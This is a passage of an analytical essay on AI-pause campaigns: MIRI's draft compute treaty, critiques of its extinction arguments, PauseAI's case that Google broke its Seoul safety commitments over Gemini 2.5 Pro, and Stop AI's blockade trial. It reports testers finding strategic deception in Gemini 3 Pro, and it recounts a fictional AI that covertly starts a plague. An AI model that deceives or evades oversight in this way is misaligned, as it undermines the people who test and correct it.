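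These limits are much stricter than FLI's, which would have let laboratories train anything up to GPT-4's level. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so the draft would forbid a new model that used even a tenth as much computation. Under the draft, companies could keep running the models they already had, including those far above the threshold. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same amount of computation.

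Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would suit a well-funded university laboratory. Running nonstop at full speed, they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes it impractical to train a large new model secretly on unmonitored chips. But they would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks, so the rule on further training of existing models would be much easier to break without being caught.

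The coalition would first have to find the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells a machine that TSMC needs. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory. They would combine sales records, intelligence and data on electricity use to find chips already sold. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that large data centres are hard to hide because they give off heat and need as much power as a small city. A data centre inside a mountain could run on diesel, but 10,000 advanced chips would need about one tanker truck of fuel a day.

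Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Developers could run existing models, but anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to show the coalition's technical body all the code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. Inspectors from both countries would be at the site, and either side could refuse permission. The technical body could also halt a run if the model began to show worrying abilities or behaviour.

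Chip controls would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what 10²⁶ achieves now. They would therefore ban research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, as well as work that would help people evade the inspectors. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

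A country suspected of breaking the rules would have five days to answer an inquiry. Other members could then impose sanctions or visa bans, appeal to the UN Security Council and, as a last resort, attack the facility with cyber or military weapons. Any member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to cooperate with measures to ensure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

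### Does the argument justify certainty?

Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would win, or what would happen before anyone built one. Kraus also argues that evolution is an imperfect analogy for AI training, because no engineer stood by to stop the process, test the results and make changes, and that developers could use AI to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment alone would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a stage in between, when AI systems are useful but still reliably avoid killing people.

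Collier thinks the argument depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the authors barely defend. If AI improves gradually, the first system capable of killing everyone will resemble earlier ones, from which developers will have learned something. Yudkowsky answered that his argument does not require a leap. Collier is more persuasive on whether disaster is certain, because without a leap it's difficult to see why lessons from weaker systems must fail. But gradual progress helps only if developers notice the warning signs and act on them.

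In the book's story of how this might go wrong, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects AI when it starts a plague. Kraus found it implausible that society would be so oblivious. By September 2026 people were arguing loudly in public about extinction, so Kraus was right about that. But public alarm had not stopped the companies, which Axios described that month as going "full speed ahead" while practically begging for regulation or a global pause.

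Other critics reject the method of argument. The reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* found "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead of evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) run the AI company Mechanize, so in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* they were responding to an accusation that their own work would destroy the world. The complaint about evidence is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but a weaker reason to assume that all will be well.

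The case for a ban can hold without certainty that superintelligence would cause extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. *Book Review* changes the book's title to "everyone (probably) dies" and still considers it very unwise to build superintelligence. But uncertainty weakens the case for blaming every developer equally. If skill and caution can reduce a 10 per cent risk, it matters who builds superintelligence first, and a careful company can again use that to justify its work.

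### Airstrikes and the power of the state

Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes attracted more attention than the rest of his article. Under a repost, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader noted that it had come up at a White House press briefing. Another was alarmed that he wanted governments to commit in advance to attacking even nuclear powers. Some critics accused him of advocating violence, and others of proposing nuclear strikes. In notes added over the next two days, he replied that every law ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force differs from unlawful violence. He meant that governments should destroy a dangerous data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, not that they should use nuclear weapons first.

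He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that threatening outsiders would be extraordinary. His precedent was Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the strike is a weak precedent for bombing a data centre in Russia, the example he used.

The MIRI team put more restraints on force. Members would have to exhaust the alternatives first, except in an emergency, and limit the damage to others. The coalition's Executive Council would review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate. Abecassis, one of the draft's authors, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition. The hardest case is a violation by the United States or China, because the council initially consists of those two countries and acts only by consensus. Each could block condemnation of its own programme,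 and the other would have to rely on its own power, as it does now.

The MIRI team modelled much of their treaty on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has helped to limit the number of nuclear states but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting the bomb. They think even one such failure would be too many with superintelligence. They admit that secret state projects might defeat their agreement, that a country that kept its chips could quickly break out of it, and that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They suggest that the two countries begin with smaller steps, such as secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs.

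A ban like this would also give governments a great deal of power over research and computing. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this in answering the objection *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. They suggest a lower limit than the treaty team, about eight H100s, and say "it does not bring us joy". They would rather obstruct a few people's interesting projects than set the limit too high and have everyone die. They answer the question *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* with "By acting soon", while dangerous training still needs huge data centres. If training keeps getting more efficient, ordinary computers would eventually be enough for it, and Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring those would be wrong.

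The defence works better for chips than for research. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a milder American and Chinese scheme, under which companies could keep training AI in data centres open to inspection. Most people would never notice the inspections. But under the MIRI draft, officials would also decide which ideas scientists may pursue and question them about their work.

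Scher and colleagues respond that racing ahead carries a greater risk of tyranny, because an aligned superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This danger is serious, but it arises only if someone solves alignment, which they think developers are not on track to do. This argument is therefore a better answer to critics who are optimistic about alignment than to those who doubt that superintelligence is coming. To these skeptics, inspectors and research bans are a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a danger they don't believe in.

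### The cost of waiting

Superintelligence might cure diseases that are killing people now, so a ban lasting decades could cost many lives. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false choice. He and Soares want people to build superintelligence eventually and think it would be a tragedy if they never did. In the meantime, doctors can use gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI. The two also recommend preserving the brains of the dying until medicine can revive them, though nobody has ever revived a person preserved this way.

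Their main reply is that a superintelligence built too soon would kill the patients along with everyone else. That reply is decisive if extinction is nearly certain, but not at Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, because some dying people might reasonably accept those odds for themselves. Yudkowsky adds that nobody has asked the sick whether they would endanger their families for a possible cure, or asked the families. This argument does not depend on his estimate of the risk, because a patient may consent to a dangerous treatment for themselves but not on behalf of everyone else.

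## PauseAI's charge that Google DeepMind broke its safety commitments

In the summer of 2025 PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking public safety promises that Google had signed in May 2024. PauseAI argued that the company broke them ten months after Google signed them, when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. This charge is much easier to check than the charge of gambling with everyone's lives. Anyone can compare what Google promised with what it did, without deciding how likely AI is to cause extinction or what Demis Hassabis privately believes about it.

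### What Google signed

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The companies described the commitments as "voluntary" in the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. No court or regulator can enforce them, so Google is bound only by its public promise.

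Some of the promises are firm. The companies promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. They also promised to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it (paragraph I), to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (paragraphs II to IV). They promised to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks (paragraph VIII).

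Other promises give the companies a lot of discretion. They agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate". In paragraph VII they promised "public transparency", except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They would still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, so Google's is the US government, even though DeepMind is based in London. The signatories did not define "deploy" and set no deadline for publishing anything about a particular model. Eight months after the summit, Belfield (2025) was still working out what paragraphs I and VII ought to mean in practice, in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*

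Google did not promise in Seoul to let the British government test its models before release. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers agreed to give pre-release access to what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, three of the four had reportedly not done so by late April 2024.

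In *The Google DeepMind Protest*, an early invitation to its protest, PauseAI wrote imprecisely that Google had pledged to test its models "with independent third-party evaluators before release". PauseAI later wrote, accurately, that Google had promised to consider, as appropriate, the results from such evaluators.

### Nearly five weeks without the main test results

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and said it beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Within days the company had offered it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, TIME reported. But it did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. The first criticism came from outside the pause campaigns. That same week, *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, called the release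 "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and pointed out that Google's announcement did not use the word "safety".

On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) says the spokesperson did not answer when asked whether government testers in Britain or the United States had examined the model. The next day Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental. She said Google wanted to try the model out in a limited way, though a release to hundreds of millions of people does not seem limited. Google would publish a card, she said, when it launched the finished product.

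Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card contained a page of benchmark scores and a handful of automated checks for harmful content. Google wrote that it had also run the tests in its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but it left out the results and mentioned no outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". He suspected that Google had either not finished its tests or decided to withhold the results until the full launch. Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

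Google published the missing results on 28 April, in a much longer version of the card. It found that the model did not reach any "critical capability level", the point at which Google thinks a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. But the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. In the version dated 9 May, Google wrote that a revised model might reach the critical level within months, and that the company was speeding up its safeguards. It also disclosed that "third party external testers" had checked whether the model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, but did not name them or report what they found. A fuller technical report followed in June.

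So for nearly five weeks people were using a model that had triggered one of Google's own safety warnings, and Google had not told the public. It is unclear when Google found out. In the May card, Google explained that tests on the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. This suggests that Google may have relied on the older tests to release Gemini 2.5 and finished the new ones afterwards. Google had also written in the April card that its evaluations took place "prior to release", but it dropped those words in May. Both details may have innocent explanations, but they make Bankston's first suspicion more plausible.

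### The mock trial and the letter

On 30 June PauseAI members staged a trial of Google outside DeepMind's offices in King's Cross. They had planned the protest around PauseAI UK's weekend conference, *PauseCon London 2025*, and expected more than 100 people, which would make it the group's biggest so far. The charge was that Google had broken its promise, but protesters also raised other concerns. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* quotes Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, as saying that without regulation AI would "kill you and your kids". Others complained that law graduates could not find work. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting", but did not respond to the accusation about Seoul.

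PauseAI volunteers then emailed their members of parliament, asking them to sign an open letter. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August, called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timeline for its future safety reports, and to state which government agencies and other outside groups test each model, and when.

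The campaign's page now lists 63 signatories. News reports put the number at 60, and MLex (2025) still gave that figure on 1 September. PauseAI UK does not explain the difference. Most likely three more people signed after journalists received the letter, though reporters may have rounded down. The 63 include 14 of the 650 members of the House of Commons and 22 members of the House of Lords. The other 27 sit in the devolved parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The signatories came from more than ten parties and included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

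The letter was unfair to Google in one respect. It said that only a "minimal" model card had appeared after a month, but did not mention that by then Google had added its dangerous-capability results, or that it had published a technical report in June. The signatories had a stronger case when they rejected the word "experimental" as an excuse. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that sells a new vehicle and asks the public to report back when the brakes fail.

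### What Google answered

A spokesperson told TIME that Google was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also named some of the outside testers for the first time: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that it gave AISI the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

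The answer is true but incomplete. Google kept revising the model until its full launch in June, so AISI could have examined it before Google considered it finished. But the public had the model before the government's testers did, and few readers would guess that from the spokesperson's description of AISI's checks as "part of our development process".

The table sets what Google did beside what it had promised.

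| Promise | What Google did | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the French summit | Published one in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025 | Kept |
| Assess risks before deploying a model (I) | Says it tested first, but did not date the tests for dangerous capabilities | Unproven |
| Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" (I) | Used outside testers, and AISI only after release | Too vague to judge |
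| Set risk thresholds and stop if a model cannot be kept below them (II–IV) | Set them and reported that the model was below them | Kept, by Google's own measurements |
| Report capabilities and limitations publicly | Published a card after 22 days | Kept late, though there was no deadline |
| Be transparent about its risk assessment (VII) | Withheld the main results for nearly five weeks | Broken in spirit |
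| Share withheld details with its home government "as appropriate" (VII) | Did not say whether American testers had the model | Too vague to judge |
| Explain the part played by governments and other outsiders (VIII) | Did not mention AISI's part until August | Broken |

Google most clearly kept its promise to publish a framework. Google had published the first version four days before the Seoul announcement, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*.

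Google's clearest breach is of paragraph VIII. The words "if at all" mean that a company that uses no outside testers has to say so, so it cannot keep the promise by staying silent. Google could reply that the paragraph requires only a general account of how it works with outsiders, not a list for each model, and sets no date. That would excuse publishing nothing on the day of the release, but it is a poor excuse for failing to answer a direct question in April about whether governments had been involved, and for leaving AISI out of the later reports. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* described this commitment as "explicitly violated", which seems right. It claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of paragraph I, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

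For safety, the worst fact in the case is that AISI received the model late, which the Seoul commitments allowed. AISI cannot prevent a dangerous release by testing a model that is already public. Google had given it earlier Gemini models, Nolan and Kahn noted, so the company knew how to arrange such tests. The public also could not easily learn what AISI found when it did get access, because the institute has mostly shared its results with government and the companies, as the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains.

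PauseAI could have relied more on an older promise. In July 2023 Google told the White House that it would publish safety reports for "all new significant model public releases" more powerful than the current frontier. An experimental model open to everyone is a public release, so Google's argument about what counts as deployment would not have helped it. PauseAI mentioned this pledge but based its case on the commitments made at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted.

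### Did Google have an excuse?

Google had signed the commitments and decided for itself when to publish, so it knew what it had promised and had control over whether it complied. The obvious excuse is competition. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that the pressure to be first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. Google was not alone. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool. Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one, and when TIME's article appeared, Elon Musk's xAI had published no report or card for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

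But competition excuses Google only if keeping the promise would have put it at a disadvantage. If the company had finished its tests before 25 March, as it says, it could have published the results that day without delaying the model. If it had not finished them, competition might explain the hurry, but Google also broke the promise in paragraph I to assess the risks first. Either way, competition is a much weaker excuse here than it would be for a company under pressure to halt training, which might lose its entire competitive position if it stopped alone.

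### Why a pause campaign asked for so little

Google could have met all three of the letter's demands and kept training stronger models as fast as before. PauseAI knew this, and wrote in its account of the protest that its "ultimate goal is a moratorium" but that it needed "basic accountability" first. It conceded that the models of 2025 were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but argued that if companies can ignore their promises while the risks are fairly low, nobody will be able to hold them to account when the stakes are higher and the competition is fiercer.

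Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies' lapses also worried the group, but that it had picked Google because DeepMind is in London. He wanted "real regulation" to replace company pledges because "voluntary commitments are just not working", and a documented failure by a famous company is useful evidence for that. He also had grounds to press the British government. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in 2024, had said during the election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

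The letter does not mention a pause, so politicians could also support PauseAI's complaint without endorsing one. Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights, said that voluntary promises "only work if they're transparent", and a person could agree with that while wanting Google to build superintelligence as soon as possible. The signatures therefore show that politicians from many parties disliked what Google had done, not that they supported halting AI development. PauseAI waited until its London march of February 2026, in the same streets, to ask chief executives to back a pause.

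The complaint about late reporting connects with the larger demand for a pause in one place, paragraph IV of the commitments, where the companies promised to stop if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. Google has therefore already agreed in principle to a kind of pause, although it sets the thresholds and does much of the measuring. Outsiders can tell whether the company is keeping that promise only if it publishes its results on time and lets independent testers check them, so campaigners who want a pause have good reason to care when results are late.

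### Did the letter change how Google tested Gemini 3 Pro?

Google released its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. PauseAI UK has pointed out that this time the company gave AISI access before the release. The group mentioned this in a list of its achievements, directly after describing the letter, implying that the letter had helped.

The only evidence for this is the order of events. The letter came less than three months earlier and criticised Google over AISI's role, so it may well have had some influence. But Google has not credited it, and there are other explanations. AISI had tested earlier Gemini models, so Google may simply have gone back to its old practice. Journalists and policy experts had been making the same complaint since March. Google was also working more closely with AISI in general, and in December Google DeepMind announced a new research agreement with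 it. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the post announcing the agreement, dates the partnership to November 2023 and does not mention any criticism. PauseAI UK would need something like an internal message or a former employee's account to show that the letter made the difference.

Google's reporting did improve. An assessment on the blog thezvi credited the company for publishing a model card and safety results with the release, instead of a month later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also summarised outside testers' findings, which the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had not done. The report says the company runs its early-warning tests for a model's "first external deployment". That phrase is closer to the letter's definition, but Google did not say whether it covers experimental releases.

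Google did not meet the letter's third demand. Its safety report called the outsiders "third party evaluator(s)" and gave no dates for their work. Isaac and Larter later named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, but did not say what each had tested. Other developers have been more open. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for one of them, including the British and American government institutes, and what each examined. The omission matters because the unnamed testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's own experts judged that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, since the model was not good enough at hiding what it did. The report gave readers no way to identify the testers and ask whether they agreed.

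## Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI and the trial that followed

PauseAI could take its complaint about Google to members of parliament because Google had signed a publicly available document. Stop AI made a much more serious accusation against OpenAI, and its members chained the company's doors partly because they hoped to argue their case before a jury.

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had split from PauseAI over civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman. Kirchner was a former electrical technician from Seattle. Reichstadter, a jeweller with a long record of civil disobedience over climate change and abortion rights, left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, cites a count of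 four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. The group modelled itself on Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, climate groups whose members block roads and buildings and accept arrest.

Stop AI demands a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence, its interim leader Matthew Hall explained in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025). MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would let governments lift its prohibition once researchers had solved alignment. Kirchner's reasoning ruled out ever lifting a ban. He told the public broadcaster KQED that nobody could prove that something smarter than people would "stay safe forever". No research programme could meet that standard, and neither could most existing technologies.

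According to a Stop AI event page, Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked the road outside one OpenAI office on 12 September 2024 and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. They planned to plead necessity, a legal defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Organisers hoped that an acquittal would leave them free to keep blocking AI offices and data centres. But an acquittal at trial would not have bound any other court, and OpenAI could still have sued them.

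### The charge of attempted murder

In November 2025 Stop AI accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on Earth" and said its protests were meant to hinder this, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. A year earlier, Kirchner had said on a podcast that he wanted to find an aggressive prosecutor who would charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. He added that he wanted to "get on the news".

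No prosecutor could prove attempted murder on the evidence Stop AI had. The charge requires an intention to kill, and knowingly exposing people to danger is a different wrong. Reichstadter did allege intention before the October 2024 blockade, writing of OpenAI's staff that "these people want to see you dead". But Stop AI mostly relied on warnings by Altman and others, such as his remark that the worst outcome of AI development would be "lights out for all of us". Someone who gives that warning and keeps developing AI may be reckless, but the warning doesn't suggest that he wants the outcome.

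At other times the group's members made the more defensible accusation that AI executives were reckless. Reichstadter said that Altman was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, found it "unconscionable" that chief executives knew the dangers and continued anyway. FLI had made the same charge in 2023, in less angry words. Whether the charge is fair depends on what the executives believed and what else they could have done.

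The word "murder" was useful in court, however, because a protester who breaks the law to interrupt a killing has a stronger claim to necessity than one who does so to obstruct a lawful business. Kirchner said in a press release for the trial that the group was acting on a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI, because letting it continue was equivalent to allowing the murder of the people he loved.

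### The blockade of 22 February 2025

The blockade that led to a conviction took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed. A KQED reporter watched Reichstadter announce that the protesters had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He then locked the front doors of the Third Street headquarters with a steel chain. Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn that the company "should not exist" if it was building something it admitted could kill everyone.

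Kaufmyn and several others sat down in front of the doors. OpenAI called 911. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026). When the protesters refused to move, police detained them and cut the chain.

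The blockade almost certainly did not delay OpenAI's research. The office was closed that Saturday, so few employees would have been arriving, although some later reports describe the blockade as an attempt to keep them from getting to work. Chaining the office door also would not have interrupted training runs in distant data centres. The protesters mainly claimed to have gained publicity. Reichstadter said that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason Altman received a subpoena.

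### Calling Altman as a witness

On 3 November 2025, an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, climbed onto the stage of a theatre in the city and held out an envelope to Altman, who was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The office told journalists that Altman was a potential witness and that its investigators had already tried to reach him at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's website. Stop AI nevertheless claimed responsibility for the interruption, and predicted that for the first time in history "a jury of normal people" would consider whether AI threatened humanity with extinction.

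Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash, or cancel, the subpoena ordering him to appear as a witness. On 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial. A judge quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn still hoped to issue it again if the court allowed a necessity defence.

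Altman's testimony probably would not have helped Kaufmyn much. He had already said in public that AI might kill everyone, and her lawyers could prove that he had said so without his testimony. They could have asked him under oath how likely he thought this was and why he kept building AI, which the campaigns would very much like to know. But the court was trying Kaufmyn, and those answers bear on Altman's culpability rather than hers.

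### The conviction and the two lengths of sentence

After several postponements, Kaufmyn became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. By then Kirchner had disappeared, and Reichstadter had spent time in the county jail after police arrested him outside OpenAI in December 2025, apparently in breach of a court order to stay away. The group had billed the trial as historic, but only about 20 people attended the press conference before Kaufmyn's hearing, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to send anyone.

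On 9 June 2026 the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, announced that a jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The name of the last offence does not mean that anyone rioted in the ordinary sense. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said the judge did so "because of first amendment issues", meaning free speech. The other three convictions stood.

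Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* explains that other reports say seven because each day in custody counts as two days towards the sentence. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) calls it a "seven-day jail sentence", which is the time she expected to spend inside. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

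Kaufmyn, by then 69, began her term on 14 August. News outlets reported that she was probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Reichstadter had already been in custody, so the claim is true only of serving a sentence after a conviction.

### Would necessity excuse the blockade?

California's standard jury instruction on necessity requires the defendant to prove six things, each to the standard of more likely than not. She must have acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil, had no adequate legal alternative, and created no greater danger than the one she avoided. She must also have believed the act was necessary, a reasonable person in her position would have believed it too, and she must not have contributed substantially to the emergency.

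Common Dreams gives two easy cases of an emergency: a passer-by who breaks a window to put out a stove fire, and a bystander who stops someone beating a child. In both, the harm has already started and the intervention ends it. Kaufmyn said at a press conference in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". Even if she was right, there is no sign that OpenAI was about to do anything decisive on that Saturday in February.

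Reichstadter answered by comparing humanity to someone being pushed towards the edge of a cliff when "no one knows how close that edge is". If the last chance to stop may pass unnoticed, waiting for an obvious emergency risks waiting too long. This is a good argument for regulating early, but it is too broad as a legal excuse. It would justify blockading any frontier developer on any day for years, and the law requires an emergency largely to prevent such open-ended permission.

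The lack of an adequate legal alternative was probably the hardest element for Kaufmyn to show. The police had offered her a legal place to protest a few feet away. PauseAI was lobbying politicians at the time, and she could have done the same. After her sentencing she said that Stop AI was turning its attention to the legislators in City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to start with Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from her years as a labour organiser.

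Her side could reply that an alternative has to be adequate, and that two years of letters and lobbying had not produced a pause. But a campaign that hasn't worked yet may still succeed, and if political failure counted as having no alternative, anyone whose campaign had failed could claim the right to break the law.

The defence was strong on the requirement that the protest not create a greater danger than the one it sought to prevent. Jenkins accused protesters of endangering public safety, but her office's account of the evidence mentions no injuries. Chaining a door could trap people inside during a fire, but that danger is small compared with the harm Kaufmyn feared. Kaufmyn had also done nothing to cause that harm, so she met the requirement that a defendant not have contributed to the emergency.

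Few people would doubt that Kaufmyn was sincere. To show that her fear was reasonable, she could point to the extinction statement that Altman and other chief executives had signed, and to Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, who testified as an expert witness. A jury could accept all of that and still reject the defence, because it requires that a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary to prevent the harm. Russell's expertise could help show that AI is dangerous, but it is much less useful for showing that locking a closed office would reduce the danger.

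The necessity defence was made for more immediate rescues than the one Stop AI might describe, in which the blockade would alarm the public and eventually produce a ban. Civil disobedience has sometimes worked that way, and someone may think Kaufmyn was morally right to try it. But on the agreed facts, she had a good case that there was a danger and a poor one that it was an emergency or that she had no alternative.

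### Did the judge let the jury decide?

A California judge can refuse to let a jury consider a necessity defense if the evidence could not support every element of it. When the trial opened, Mishaan still had to persuade Begert to allow the defense. Kaufmyn guessed that the trial would last about ten days with the necessity defense and less without it.

It is unclear whether Begert let the jury consider the necessity defence. The best evidence that he did is Russell's testimony, since an AI researcher would have little to add on whether Kaufmyn had blocked a door. The Israeli report *הראשונה בעולם* ("First in the world", ynet, 2026) says the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law, which implies that jurors weighed the defence. But the report draws on American and British coverage and does not describe the judge's instructions. Neither the San Francisco District Attorney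 nor Gazetteer SF mentions a ruling on necessity. Begert could have heard Russell and then decided that the evidence fell short, in which case the jury would have had to ignore the defence. The court's record of the jury instructions would show whether he did.

Other judges have differed on the necessity defense. In 2023, a California judge barred the animal-rights activist Wayne Hsiung from arguing necessity, though he said he was rescuing animals from criminal cruelty, The Intercept (2023) reported. *L3Harris Protesters Found Innocent of Law-Breaking* (Mottern, 2025) describes a Massachusetts case in which four people who had protested in the lobby of the weapons maker L3Harris argued necessity in December 2025. A judge found them not responsible for trespass and disturbing the peace. The outcome was encouraging for Kaufmyn but set no precedent, because the case was in another state and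 was decided by a judge without a jury.

Judges can be wary of this evidence. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the federal judge hearing Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI barred Russell, a witness for Musk, from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios. That ruling did not bind Begert, who was trying a criminal case with different issues.

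### What the verdict says about OpenAI

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty. If Begert did not let the jurors consider the necessity defence, they never had to consider OpenAI's conduct. If he did, they may have rejected the defence because of the empty office or the nearby sidewalk, even if they agreed with all of Russell's testimony. Jurors do not give reasons for a guilty verdict, so the verdict does not show what they thought of the danger.

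Jenkins called the result a "resounding message" against protesters who endanger public safety as a means to an end. Kaufmyn was surprised that jurors could convict her after hearing Russell, and said it made her "disappointed in humans". Both treated the verdict as a judgement on the protest's cause or methods in general, but the jury's task was to apply four sections of the penal code to one afternoon's events.

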